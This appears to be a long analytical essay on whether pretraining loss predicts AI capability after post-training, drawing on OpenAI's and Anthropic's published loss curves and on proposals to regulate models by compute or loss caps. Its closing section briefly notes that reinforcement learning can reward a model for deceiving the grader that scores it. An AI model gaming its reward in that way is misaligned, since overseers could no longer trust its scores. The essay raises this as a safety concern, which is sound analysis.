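The losses are equal because 1% is the geometric mean of 10% and 0.1%. With groups of 16 attempts, RL would at first have a correct attempt to reinforce on 42% of problems for model B and on only 15% for model A. With 500 attempts, A is ahead, since half the problems remain very hard for B. Which model is the better starting point depends on how many attempts the developer can run, and can't be determined from the loss. Average loss on general text is even less directly related to success on these problems than the loss in this example, which is measured on the answers themselves.

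Low loss does guarantee some coverage. Chen and colleagues prove that Cov_N is at most D / ln(N/e), where D is the gap between the model's loss on a whole response and the lowest possible loss. But D tends to grow with the length of the response. If D is 5 nats and N is 1,000, up to 85% of responses could still be out of reach, so the bound is nearly useless. In their theory, however, next-token prediction can produce much better coverage than this bound implies, so pretraining prepares a model for RL even where its loss on long responses is high.

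They also trained models to find paths through graphs. The gap D kept shrinking during training while coverage sometimes got worse, and when N was large, coverage predicted success in N attempts better than D did. The proofs are about picking the best of N samples. Coverage is probably necessary for RL too, but the theory for RL is less complete. Developers can't measure coverage exactly because nobody knows the true distribution of the data, so in practice they have to use pass@k on a set of test problems instead. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, checkpoints with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k afterwards.

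Pretraining loss can nevertheless be an excellent predictor when the recipe is fixed. Shen and colleagues ran RL on chess models that differed in size and length of pretraining, and described the results with

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is accuracy after RL, L is pretraining loss, C is RL compute and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of it. N is now the number of parameters, and T is the number of pretraining tokens. Loss determines a model's accuracy at C_ref, and g is the gain in accuracy from each further tenfold increase in RL compute. The rank correlation between loss and accuracy after RL was −0.93 with little RL compute and −0.99 with the most. Loss predicted accuracy after extensive RL better than accuracy just before RL did. The gain per tenfold increase depended mainly on T.

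A 1-billion-parameter language model showed the same pattern in mathematics, across 14 checkpoints pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens. This is consistent with the coverage argument, because when models share their data, the probabilities of good answers tend to rise together as the loss falls, so loss can stand in for coverage. Shen and colleagues did not test models that reach the same loss with different data, which could differ in coverage. Their formula also requires the amount of RL to predict the final score from the loss.

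Predictions are much weaker for individual problems. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) tried to predict which problems a new post-training run would improve. The best signal from the base model alone had a correlation with the actual gains of 0.36 for one base model and 0.17 for another. Gains in another model already post-trained from the same base predicted the actual gains better.

A base model's benchmark scores can also be a misleading guide to its performance after post-training. Between two checkpoints in *No Second Run* (2026), the average score before fine-tuning fell from 61.41 to 60.76 while the score after fine-tuning rose from 66.22 to 66.83, although differences this small may be partly noise. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) instead scores base models on how well they tell good responses from bad ones. That score broadly matched the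 ranking of three Qwen models after RL on HealthBench, a test of health advice that needs a detailed marking scheme because there is no single right answer. Three models are too few to establish the method, but few other studies have tried to predict the results of RL outside mathematics and games.

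## What do the loss figures published by OpenAI and Anthropic show?

Most of the evidence so far comes from open models, because the companies with the strongest models had kept their losses secret. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, accepting that this would show competitors where OpenAI stands. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve.

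OpenAI and Anthropic each had a period when their models' capability rose a lot while pretraining loss barely moved. In 2026 the loss of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster than before, but capability gains did not speed up to match. Neither pattern fits a fixed relationship between loss and capability.

### Two series on two codebases

OpenAI measured loss on the same held-out code for all its models. Anthropic also measured loss on its own code, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report. Neither codebase is public, so outsiders can't score other models on the same text.

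The absolute losses in the two series cannot be compared. Claude 1, Anthropic's model from March 2023, has a loss of 0.313, while OpenAI's best unreleased model of November 2026 has a loss of 0.732. Claude 1's lower loss does not show that it is the better predictor. Anthropic may have tested on more repetitive code or used a different unit, such as loss per byte instead of per token.

A difference in units would not affect percentage changes. Between mid-2024 and November 2026, OpenAI's loss fell from 0.904 to 0.732 and Anthropic's fell from 0.279 to 0.225, a drop of 19% in each case. The match may be a coincidence, because each text has its own lowest achievable loss. If that floor were 0.5 for OpenAI's code and 0.1 for Anthropic's, OpenAI would have removed 43% of the loss above the floor and Anthropic 30%. It is safest to compare when each curve became steeper or flatter.

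Pachocki concedes this problem. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses that he names himself: losses are hard to compare between laboratories, they are not tied to evaluations that someone could act on, they don't reflect advances outside pretraining, and the lowest achievable loss is unknown.

OpenAI and Anthropic both plotted loss against time. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would show how the relationship between compute and loss has changed. Kaplan only partly addresses this. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and he thinks total training compute now reflects capability much less well than loss does.

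### Capability at the same loss

Kaplan compared the losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The figures below come from his charts, as reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). oaoage gives the same figures for the seven oldest models, apart from rounding.

| Model | Pretraining loss (own company's code) | AECI |
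|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.732 | not published |
| **Anthropic** | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
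| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 is 22 points, though o3's loss is only 0.002 lower. For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on the public index. OpenAI used RL to train o1 and o3 to reason at length, and the nearly identical losses suggest that their base models were very similar to GPT-4o's.

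The three Sonnet models have the same loss, but their scores span 10.5 points. Most of the improvement came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first Claude model that could reason at length before answering.

These gaps of 15 and 22 points are too large to be measurement noise. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the uncertainty range for Gemini 3 Pro on the public index runs from 151.5 to 158.4. An error of that size could explain a difference of only two or three points between models.

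GPT-4.5 and o3 are the clearest case of loss ranking two models in the wrong order. GPT-4.5's loss is well below o3's, yet it scores 12 points lower. GPT-4.5 was a larger model without o3's training in long reasoning, so GPT-4o is a fairer comparison. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and its score is 10 points higher, as one would expect if lower loss helps when post-training is similar.

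Scores from the two companies are harder to compare. 机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one. The one-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 is therefore weak evidence that either model is better.

### What one period predicts for the next

The capability gain for a given drop in loss differed between two pairs of models. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, capability rose by 3.6 points for each 0.01 drop in loss. Between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by 0.141. At the first pair's rate, the score would have risen by 50 points to 199, but it reached 176.4, 23 points less than that.

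The Claude models released or built in 2026 look more regular. A straight line fitted to the seven in the table comes within 2.6 points of each, with a slope of 5.6 points per 0.01 of loss. Extended back to a loss of 0.279, though, the line predicts a score of about 155. The three Sonnet models from two years earlier scored between 130 and 140.5, so the line overestimates their scores by 15 to 25 points.

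Predicting forwards is no more reliable. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5, the score rose by 29.4 points as loss fell by 0.029. At that rate, Anthropic's November model should have scored about 195, but it scored 186.3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the same loss as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but starting from it raises the prediction to 204.

One problem is that loss and post-training improved together, so a slope fitted to both wrongly credits lower loss with some of the gains from RL. Comparing Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.2 reduces this problem because they entered post-training in the same batch. Fable 5.2's loss is 0.006 lower and its score is 2 points higher, or 3.3 points per 0.01 of loss. If that rate held for earlier models, lower loss would explain only about 10 of the 29 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5. This estimate is very rough, since a 2-point gap could easily be noise.

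Ivanov dealt with the problem by predicting ECI from loss and release date together:

ECI ≈ a − b · L + c · t

L is the base model's loss, adjusted for its tokenizer, t is the release date in years, and a, b and c are fitted constants. The equation explained 90% of the variation among 19 open reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026. The estimate of c was 6.9, so among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points per year of release date, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. Loss is therefore still informative, but only when the model's approximate release date is also known.

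Scores at a fixed loss rose faster in the closed models, by about 24 points a year from GPT-4o to o3 and about 16 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet. These pairs include the first move to long reasoning, which Ivanov's sample leaves out because it contains only reasoning models.

### The acceleration in OpenAI's loss

In an analysis for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of the 13 models in OpenAI's series. Loss falls by 0.022 a year on the first line. After a break in February 2026, it falls by 0.156 a year on the second, 7.1 times as fast. Loss dropped by about 0.12 on the second line in the nine months after the break, compared with less than 0.02 if the earlier rate had continued.

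The ratio depends on how one fits the trend. METR gives a range of roughly four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. The steep part of the trend is also based on a handful of models. Cotra and colleagues left the internal model out of their fit. Its loss is 0.029 below that of GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in the same month, so it is about ten weeks ahead at the new rate. Such a lead is normal, since companies finish training models before they release them.

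The ratio is large because the earlier line is unusually flat. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that GPT-5.5 only matched GPT-4.5. The contrast is smaller if we count only new lows. The lowest loss fell by about 0.11 in the two to three years from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5, and by about the same amount in the 21 months from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. Still, nearly all of the second drop came after GPT-5.5, so the end of the curve is steep by either measure.

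One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. The pseudonymous commentator gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, criticises METR for leaving this out. According to gw, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from that month, known as Spud, in similar terms. gw estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so there was time for another, larger run.

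gw offers this as the hypothesis that others have to beat and does not claim to know it is true. It matters for forecasting, because a company can use up a backlog only once. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, as overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports. Starting from 0.732 in November 2026, OpenAI would reach that range in two and a half to four months at the new rate. At the old rate it would take between one and a half and two and a half years.

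Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but METR finds this less clear than in OpenAI's case, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before then. It fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.279 for the Sonnet models and 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Over half of the fall from the Sonnet models to the latest internal model had happened by April. The rest of the evidence for an acceleration depends heavily on the internal models, since loss among released models fell by only 0.013 between Mythos Preview and Fable 5.2.

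### Could the curve be a measurement artefact?

The possible change of tokenizer affects the flat part of OpenAI's curve most. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer, and GPT-4o used the newer o200k. If OpenAI reports loss per token without a correction, and each new token covers, say, 5% more code, then GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 equals 0.861 per old token. That would make GPT-4o clearly better than GPT-4, at 0.91, instead of nearly tied with it. I roughly calculate that this alone would cut METR's ratio from seven to around four. The acceleration would remain, and the comparison between GPT-4o, o1 and o3 would not change unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

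OpenAI also acknowledges that its held-out set is small. All the models predicted the same text, so much of the sampling error cancels when one model is compared with another. The 0.002 difference between o1 and o3 is still too small to rely on, but the size of the set is only a weak reason to doubt a fall of 0.14. A larger concern is that a small sample of one company's code may not represent anything more general.

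The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but does not rule it out. One version of this objection is that recent models train on more code, so their loss on code falls faster than their general ability rises. This would also explain why capability did not jump. In the invented example of models A and B, a change in the training mix likewise lowered the loss on mathematics but not on prose.

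In the open models that Ivanov studied, loss on code correlated strongly with loss on other recent text, which makes the objection less likely to hold in general. OpenAI may still have shifted its training towards code like its own, and ruling that out would require a second series of OpenAI losses, measured on ordinary prose.

### Why capability did not jump as well

METR found no break in ECI or its own METR Capability Index (MCI) at the point where OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. The table suggests the same. From GPT-4o to o3, AECI rose by about 24 points a year while loss was flat. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, it rose by about 17 points a year while loss fell by 0.141. Two models are too few to show whether progress sped up partway through 2026, but the rate of AECI growth shows no sign of anything near a sevenfold increase.

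METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich proposed an explanation on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. They suggest that benchmark scores depend on both how well the base model predicts text and how effectively the finished model uses additional output tokens, for instance to reason before it answers. ECI and MCI allow models to use many tokens, so using them more effectively can raise scores while loss stays the same. The balance between the two factors differed among OpenAI's models. METR published the idea as a research note, which it reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

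This fits the table well for 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI's gains came with almost no change in loss. For 2026, it needs a further assumption: if lower loss began to contribute much more but total progress did not speed up, the contribution from better use of tokens must have slowed at about the same time. That would be an odd coincidence unless the two changes are connected, perhaps because OpenAI moved staff and compute from RL back to pretraining.

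A second possibility is that ECI is poorly suited to detecting a change at one company. In a late 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous author separates the index by laboratory. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, and its models then overtook OpenAI's. The industry's best score therefore reflected OpenAI's progress first and Anthropic's later, so a change in OpenAI's pretraining in 2026 might hardly affect it.

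Capability and loss also changed pace at different times. Epoch AI estimates that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024. It finds a similar but smaller acceleration of 40% in October 2024 on METR's time-horizon benchmark, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat throughout 2024, so its largest known acceleration in capability happened without an acceleration in loss. Capability growth has so far not sped up alongside OpenAI's largest acceleration in loss either.

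nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's break in late 2025 was simply the arrival of large-scale RL for reasoning, which OpenAI had adopted earlier. The loss figures complicate this. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.279 to 0.250 between February 2025 and April 2026, so better pretraining could explain part of the speed-up too.

### Does loss limit what post-training can achieve?

Pachocki thinks the methods applied after pretraining mostly harness intelligence that comes from compression. The table rules out the simplest version of this view, in which loss alone determines capability. Pachocki does not defend that version, and he lists advances outside pretraining as a weakness of his own measure. A more plausible version is that loss limits how capable a model can become, and post-training brings the model closer to that limit.

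If so, gains at a fixed loss should shrink as models approach the ceiling. OpenAI's gains shrank from 15.5 points between GPT-4o and o1 to 6.5 between o1 and o3. Anthropic's gains grew from 2.9 points between the first two Sonnet models to 7.6 between the last two. This is a very weak test, because there are only two steps per company and no information on how much effort went into them.

The top of the table gives better support for a ceiling. No model with a loss from the earlier period scores above 149, and every 2026 model in the table scores at least 169.9. Pachocki adds that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. But the 2026 models also benefited from two more years of progress in post-training, so the pattern would look much the same if RL had caused most of the improvement. Nobody forecast the mathematical results from the loss,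 either. In a comment that Don't Worry About the Vase quotes, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but he argues that large-scale RL has produced big gains in capability with almost no change in loss. On this reading, a low loss indicates that a model will be at least fairly capable, but a model with a high loss may still be strong.

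The scores in the table fit the floor well. For OpenAI, the lowest score at each level of loss rises from 127 at about 0.90 to 137 at 0.876 and 176.4 at 0.761. GPT-4.5 is consistent with the floor because it still scores higher than GPT-4o, although it looks like an anomaly if loss determines capability. Anthropic's models include one small exception. The August internal model has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scores 1.6 points less, a difference well within the likely error.

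This claim is weaker than Pachocki's. It also depends on competent post-training, since a base model with a very low loss could still do badly on benchmarks if nobody had trained it to answer questions. All the models in the table come from two companies that are good at post-training and had strong incentives to do it well.

The two readings differ most in their predictions for an old base model with the newest post-training, a combination neither company has described. Anthropic could apply the post-training methods it used for Fable 5.2 to the base model of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a loss of 0.279. If the result scored around 150, better pretraining would account for much of the progress since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as Pachocki's view implies. A score above 170 would mean that post-training accounted for most of that progress, and that a loss of 0.279 had never limited capability much.

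## Which links would change if compute or loss were capped?

If pretraining loss were capped, developers could not improve the base model past a certain point, but they could keep improving post-training. The normal product would become an old base model with the newest post-training. A cap on compute would let them improve both, as long as they stayed within it. The curves in the earlier sections come from years with neither cap, when developers had no reason to look for ways around one.

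### The Lucas critique

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that patterns in past data are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. The standard example is inflation and unemployment. For years, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, which suggested that governments could create jobs by letting prices rise faster. But this was partly because people did not expect the inflation. When governments tried to exploit the pattern, workers and firms came to expect rising prices and built them into wage agreements, and the extra jobs disappeared.

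A structural relationship stays the same when a policy changes the incentives or limits under which people work, while a relationship that has only been observed under past incentives may not hold under new ones. Both can forecast well until the policy changes, so a good forecasting record does not show which kind a relationship is.

For AI, let y be capability, x the quantity that a policy caps, and m everything else that a developer chooses, such as the data, the architecture and the amount of RL. Past models show

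y = f(x, m(x))

where m(x) stands for the methods that developers chose at each level of x when nobody limited it. Under a cap x̄, a developer can keep the old methods or switch to others, m′, that suit the cap better. The old methods are still available, so a developer who wants capability should end up with

f(x̄, m′) ≥ f(x̄, m(x̄))

The fitted curve therefore tends to underestimate what a capped developer will build. The size of the error depends on how much room the cap leaves for improving m, which differs between the four links.

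The link between compute and loss is structural only when the training procedure and data are fixed. No law can change how fast that procedure reduces loss on that data, but developers choose both, and their choices determine the constants of the loss curve.

The link between loss and task performance is the closest to structural, since it barely changed when researchers varied the tokenizer, the architecture or the usual optimisation settings. It does change with the data mix, which a developer under a loss cap would have good reason to alter.

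The scoring link is arithmetic, so the same probabilities on the same questions give the same score under any policy. The score becomes unreliable when a policy depends on it, because developers then have a reason to produce a misleading one.

The post-training link is the least structural of the four, because it depends on how much RL a developer does and how good the harness is. A cap that restricts neither gives developers more reason to work on both.

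### Compute thresholds and Anthropic's disclosure

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to "frontier models", which both laws define as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers of these models have to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but neither law caps compute or loss. Both a compute threshold and a compute cap depend on the assumption that training compute identifies the models powerful enough to matter.

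On 4 December 2026, Anthropic gave a strong reason to doubt this when it said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that some took considerably less, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He also said that because the rules relied on the 10²⁶ threshold, they had already failed to cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

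*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), written by a pseudonymous commentator, reports from a later clarification that the figure includes RL and other post-training. Anthropic had therefore not simply moved its compute to a stage the figure excludes.

Anthropic probably did not keep its training runs small to avoid regulation. The company supported SB 53 but called its 10²⁶ threshold a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵, the figure the European Union's AI Act already uses for its strictest category of general-purpose models. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes its training is more efficient. The relationship between compute and capability seems to have shifted without any policy causing it to, which is a reason to doubt that it would stay stable under one.

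Lowering the threshold tenfold would make up for about 15 months of progress if the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, one of the estimates discussed earlier, and about 25 months if it falls threefold a year. To keep pace with sixfold progress, a threshold of 10²⁵ would have to fall within two years to about 3 × 10²³, roughly the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. A threshold that low would cover many developers whose models are far behind the frontier, unless the law also exempted small companies, as SB 53 does for its heaviest duties.

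The disclosure matters even more for agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. backslashN cites Plan A, a proposed framework under which developers would publish their algorithmic advances. Its designers considered this safe because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit the advances. If a frontier model takes less than 10²⁶ FLOP, smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train one. Another commenter in the same discussion concludes that secret projects would be easier than the plan assumes, so a pause could not last as long.

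In reply, the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of its models. The most capable ones, Mythos and Fable, may have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and Opus 5.5 probably did too. Nesov reasons that if Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and methods discovered since then are about three times as efficient, a developer would still need about 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, and more to match Fable 5.2. On these guesses, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would still restrict the strongest models for now, but after another threefold gain in efficiency, a model like Fable 5 would fall well below the limit.

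The effect of a FLOP cap also depends on the precision of the operations it counts. Chips can do arithmetic at different levels of precision, and low-precision operations are faster. According to Nesov, 8-bit operations run 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit ones on Nvidia's Rubin chips, compared with twice as fast on older chips. A cap that counts all operations equally would encourage developers to use more precise ones, because each would contribute more to training. A cap on the number of chips would instead encourage them to use less precise operations, because each chip can do more of them in the same time.

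### Better algorithms or more post-training

A developer with a fixed compute budget can still raise capability by improving pretraining or post-training. Better data, architectures and optimisers lower the loss for the same compute, which changes the compute-to-loss link. More or better post-training raises capability at the same loss, which changes the post-training link. Someone who knows both the compute and the loss can roughly tell which one improved. If compute stays at the cap while loss keeps falling, pretraining methods are improving. If scores rise while compute and loss stay the same, the gain usually comes from post-training.

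Even without a cap on compute or loss, Anthropic's loss fell through 2026 while most of its models stayed under 10²⁶ FLOP, and capability rose from GPT-4o to o1 with no change in loss. McCandlish's "algorithms" may include improvements to RL, so we can't tell from his statement how much RL and other algorithmic improvements each contributed.

Moving compute from pretraining to RL can raise downstream scores a lot with only a small increase in loss. If loss falls with compute as C^(−0.05), the exponent used in the first section, cutting pretraining compute by a tenth raises loss by only about 0.5%. When Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1, the score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. The additional training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Epoch AI had to guess that o1 was built on GPT-4o, but the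 two models' identical losses support the guess.

How much capability a developer can gain by expanding RL under a cap depends on what the cap counts. A cap on pretraining compute alone would leave RL unlimited. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and RL along with the original training, and under a cap defined that way, more RL eventually means less pretraining. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. If it starts at a tenth of pretraining compute, one such increase would make the two equal. After that, a developer at the cap could not gain much more capability just by expanding RL and would have to make RL more efficient.

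Other uses of compute are easier to leave out of the count. Epoch AI lists three:

- In distillation, rules usually count only the small model's training compute and leave out the larger model's.
- Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as Microsoft budgeted for pretraining. The EU's AI Act counts such compute, but the US executive order of 2023, which is no longer in force, did not.
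- Reward models, which grade a model's attempts during RL, need training of their own, and developers may have them judge millions of responses.

These practices are already common, and developers could use them to get around a cap on each training run. A developer might train one model up to the limit, have it write data for a second, and repeat. Each run would comply, but the last model would benefit from all the compute used before it. A regulator could add the earlier compute to the total, but would then have to decide how to divide one teacher's compute among perhaps dozens of students.

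Tools add capability after training, so no cap on training compute could prevent these gains. Epoch AI's example is Claude Code, which gives a Claude model access to a programming environment and makes it far more useful for coding without additional training.

Epoch AI still sees advantages in measuring compute. A developer decides roughly how much to use before training starts, an auditor can check the amount afterwards, and the figure can be compared between companies. On this view, compute is good enough for deciding which models deserve a closer look, even if it predicts their capability poorly. That is a reasonable argument for a threshold, but a weaker argument for a cap, because a cap would allow every model below the limit, however capable.

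### Would a compute cap slow algorithmic progress?

The effect of a cap over several years depends heavily on whether researchers keep finding better methods. They need compute to test ideas, so a limit on compute might also slow the discovery of those methods.

The effect of a freeze on compute depends on whether methods can improve without compute growth. Suppose, hypothetically, that the best models gain 12 points a year on a capability index, 6 from growing compute and 6 from better methods. A freeze would leave a gain of 6 points a year if methods improve independently of compute, but no gain if they improve only in proportion to compute growth.

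Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue for the second view in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assumed that investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress. Compute and time horizons, or task lengths, had both grown at steady rates since 2019. From this they derived that the growth of time horizons is proportional to the growth of compute, so slower compute growth could delay new capabilities considerably.

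Barnett (2025) concludes in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* that compute caps alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Barnett estimated how much compute went into developing each of 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. Half of them would have been possible even if developers had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight Nvidia H100 chips.

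Neither study settles the matter. The first relies on a period in which compute and algorithms improved together, so its data can't show what happens when only one of them stops growing, which is the situation Lucas warned about. The study's model also assumes that there is no runaway process in which AI improves its own software without more compute. McCandlish thinks progress could speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. If so, past spending on compute is a poor guide to future progress.

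Barnett's count gives every innovation equal weight, although the half that needed more compute may include the most valuable ones. A method that works in a small experiment can also fail in a large model, and a strict cap would stop developers from training a large model to check, as they could in the past. Some of the largest known efficiency gains appear only at large scale, so researchers limited to small experiments might overlook the best ideas.

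A cap on single training runs would probably slow the search for better training methods much less than a cap on all research compute, because developers could still run as many smaller experiments as they could afford. They might even run more, using the money and chips freed by the cap. Progress on the compute-to-loss link would then continue at roughly its present rate, at least for methods that developers can discover using small models.

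### The case for capping loss

Under a compute cap, a developer could still lower its model's loss by pretraining more efficiently. A cap on loss would prevent this, because a more efficient developer would reach the same limit with less compute. For this reason, the commentator Tenobrus, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, considers loss a better basis for a cap than compute alone. Ajeya Cotra of METR likewise calls loss a natural metric for setting limits.

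Pachocki proposes that developers agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces the full argument. Pachocki regards progress on compression as the main source of surprising new capabilities, and expects more of them at a loss that OpenAI could reach soon. Nobody knows what they will be, so developers may not be testing for them. A limit on loss would not depend on having the right test ready, and it would work the same way whether people or AI systems did the research.

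A developer can also check the loss during pretraining and stop before crossing the limit.

Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic's tokenizer cuts text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers its loss per token. An unadjusted limit on loss would make Anthropic's models seem closer to it than they are. Three people who defended the proposal on OpenAI's behalf replied that it was not yet specific and that an adjustment would be easy. They are right about tokenizers, because measuring loss in bits per byte solves most of the problem. Agreeing on which text to measure it on would be harder. OpenAI and Anthropic each use private code, so a common limit would need a shared collection of text that neither company had trained on and that both considered a fair test.

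### Making the loss look worse

A loss cap would give developers a reason to make their models look worse than they are, whereas benchmarks normally reward making them look better. Raising the measured loss is easy to do. In an extreme example from Ivanov, a model assigns zero probability to the letter Z. Its perplexity becomes infinite as soon as the test text contains a Z, but its other abilities need not suffer.

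A developer could also evade a loss limit in a way that would be hard to notice. Suppose models may not have a loss below 0.70 nats per token, and a base model has a loss of 0.69. One common formatting token makes up 0.5% of the test text, and the developer trains the model to give it about 55 times less probability than it should have. The loss on each of those tokens rises by ln 55, or about 4 nats, so the average loss rises by 0.005 × 4 = 0.02 nats to 0.71, which complies with the limit. The model can still program as well as before, and a little post-training would correct the formatting.

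Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, considers loss very easy to manipulate. Davidmanheim answers that most other plausible metrics are easier to manipulate, although a developer could trivially sabotage its result on a known text. Both can be right, because loss is a good measure in ordinary research, where developers rarely have a reason to worsen their own, but a cap would give them one. An auditor could choose the text in secret, or briefly fine-tune every base model on similar text before measuring its loss, which should undo crude sabotage. No developer is known to have inflated its loss on purpose, since until now nobody would have gained from it.

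Developers could also stay within a cap without cheating. They could choose training data that help more with valuable tasks than with the test text, which would change the relationship between loss and task performance. In experiments on data mixes, two models with the same average loss on general text differed widely on exam questions. A developer could instead stop pretraining just above the loss limit and move its best data into a later stage that it classes as post-training. The boundary between the stages is already vague. Nesov infers from the published curves that OpenAI and Anthropic probably both continue pretraining from earlier models, so a rule would have to specify which version of a model counts.

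### More reinforcement learning or more hidden reasoning

The main objection to a loss cap is that it leaves out post-training. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's argument that loss sets a minimum for a model's capability but no maximum. For example, a cap at 0.88 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on Anthropic's index.

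In Ivanov's regression, open reasoning models with the same loss still improved about half as fast as the best open models overall. From this, Ivanov roughly estimates that a loss cap could at most halve the speed of progress, so gaining 20 points would take about 2.9 years instead of 1.5. Ivanov adds that this slowdown may still be worth having and could even be the right amount.

The estimate assumes that post-training would improve as fast under a cap as it did without one. It could improve faster, because companies would move researchers and compute into it. Ivanov therefore treats half as the largest slowdown a cap could cause. But the estimate could also be too low. If a base model limits what RL can get out of it, as Pachocki's view suggests, gains at a fixed loss would eventually shrink, and the slowdown would exceed half. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to closed models,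 especially once a cap has made post-training the only way to improve them.

The shift towards RL might also make models less safe. According to Faisal, Kaplan expects a cap on pretraining to encourage smaller base models with heavier post-training, which may be harder to align. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports the same concern and also that companies could use the time under a cap to look for better ways to train models. Capability might then jump when the limit rises instead of growing gradually.

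RL raises particular concerns about alignment because it reinforces whatever earns a reward, which may include deceiving the program or model that assigns it. Researchers still know little about which traits spread this way. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait, such as a misaligned one, more common. Without such measurements for large models, it's hard to say how much more dangerous a heavily post-trained model would be than one that reached the same capability through better pretraining.

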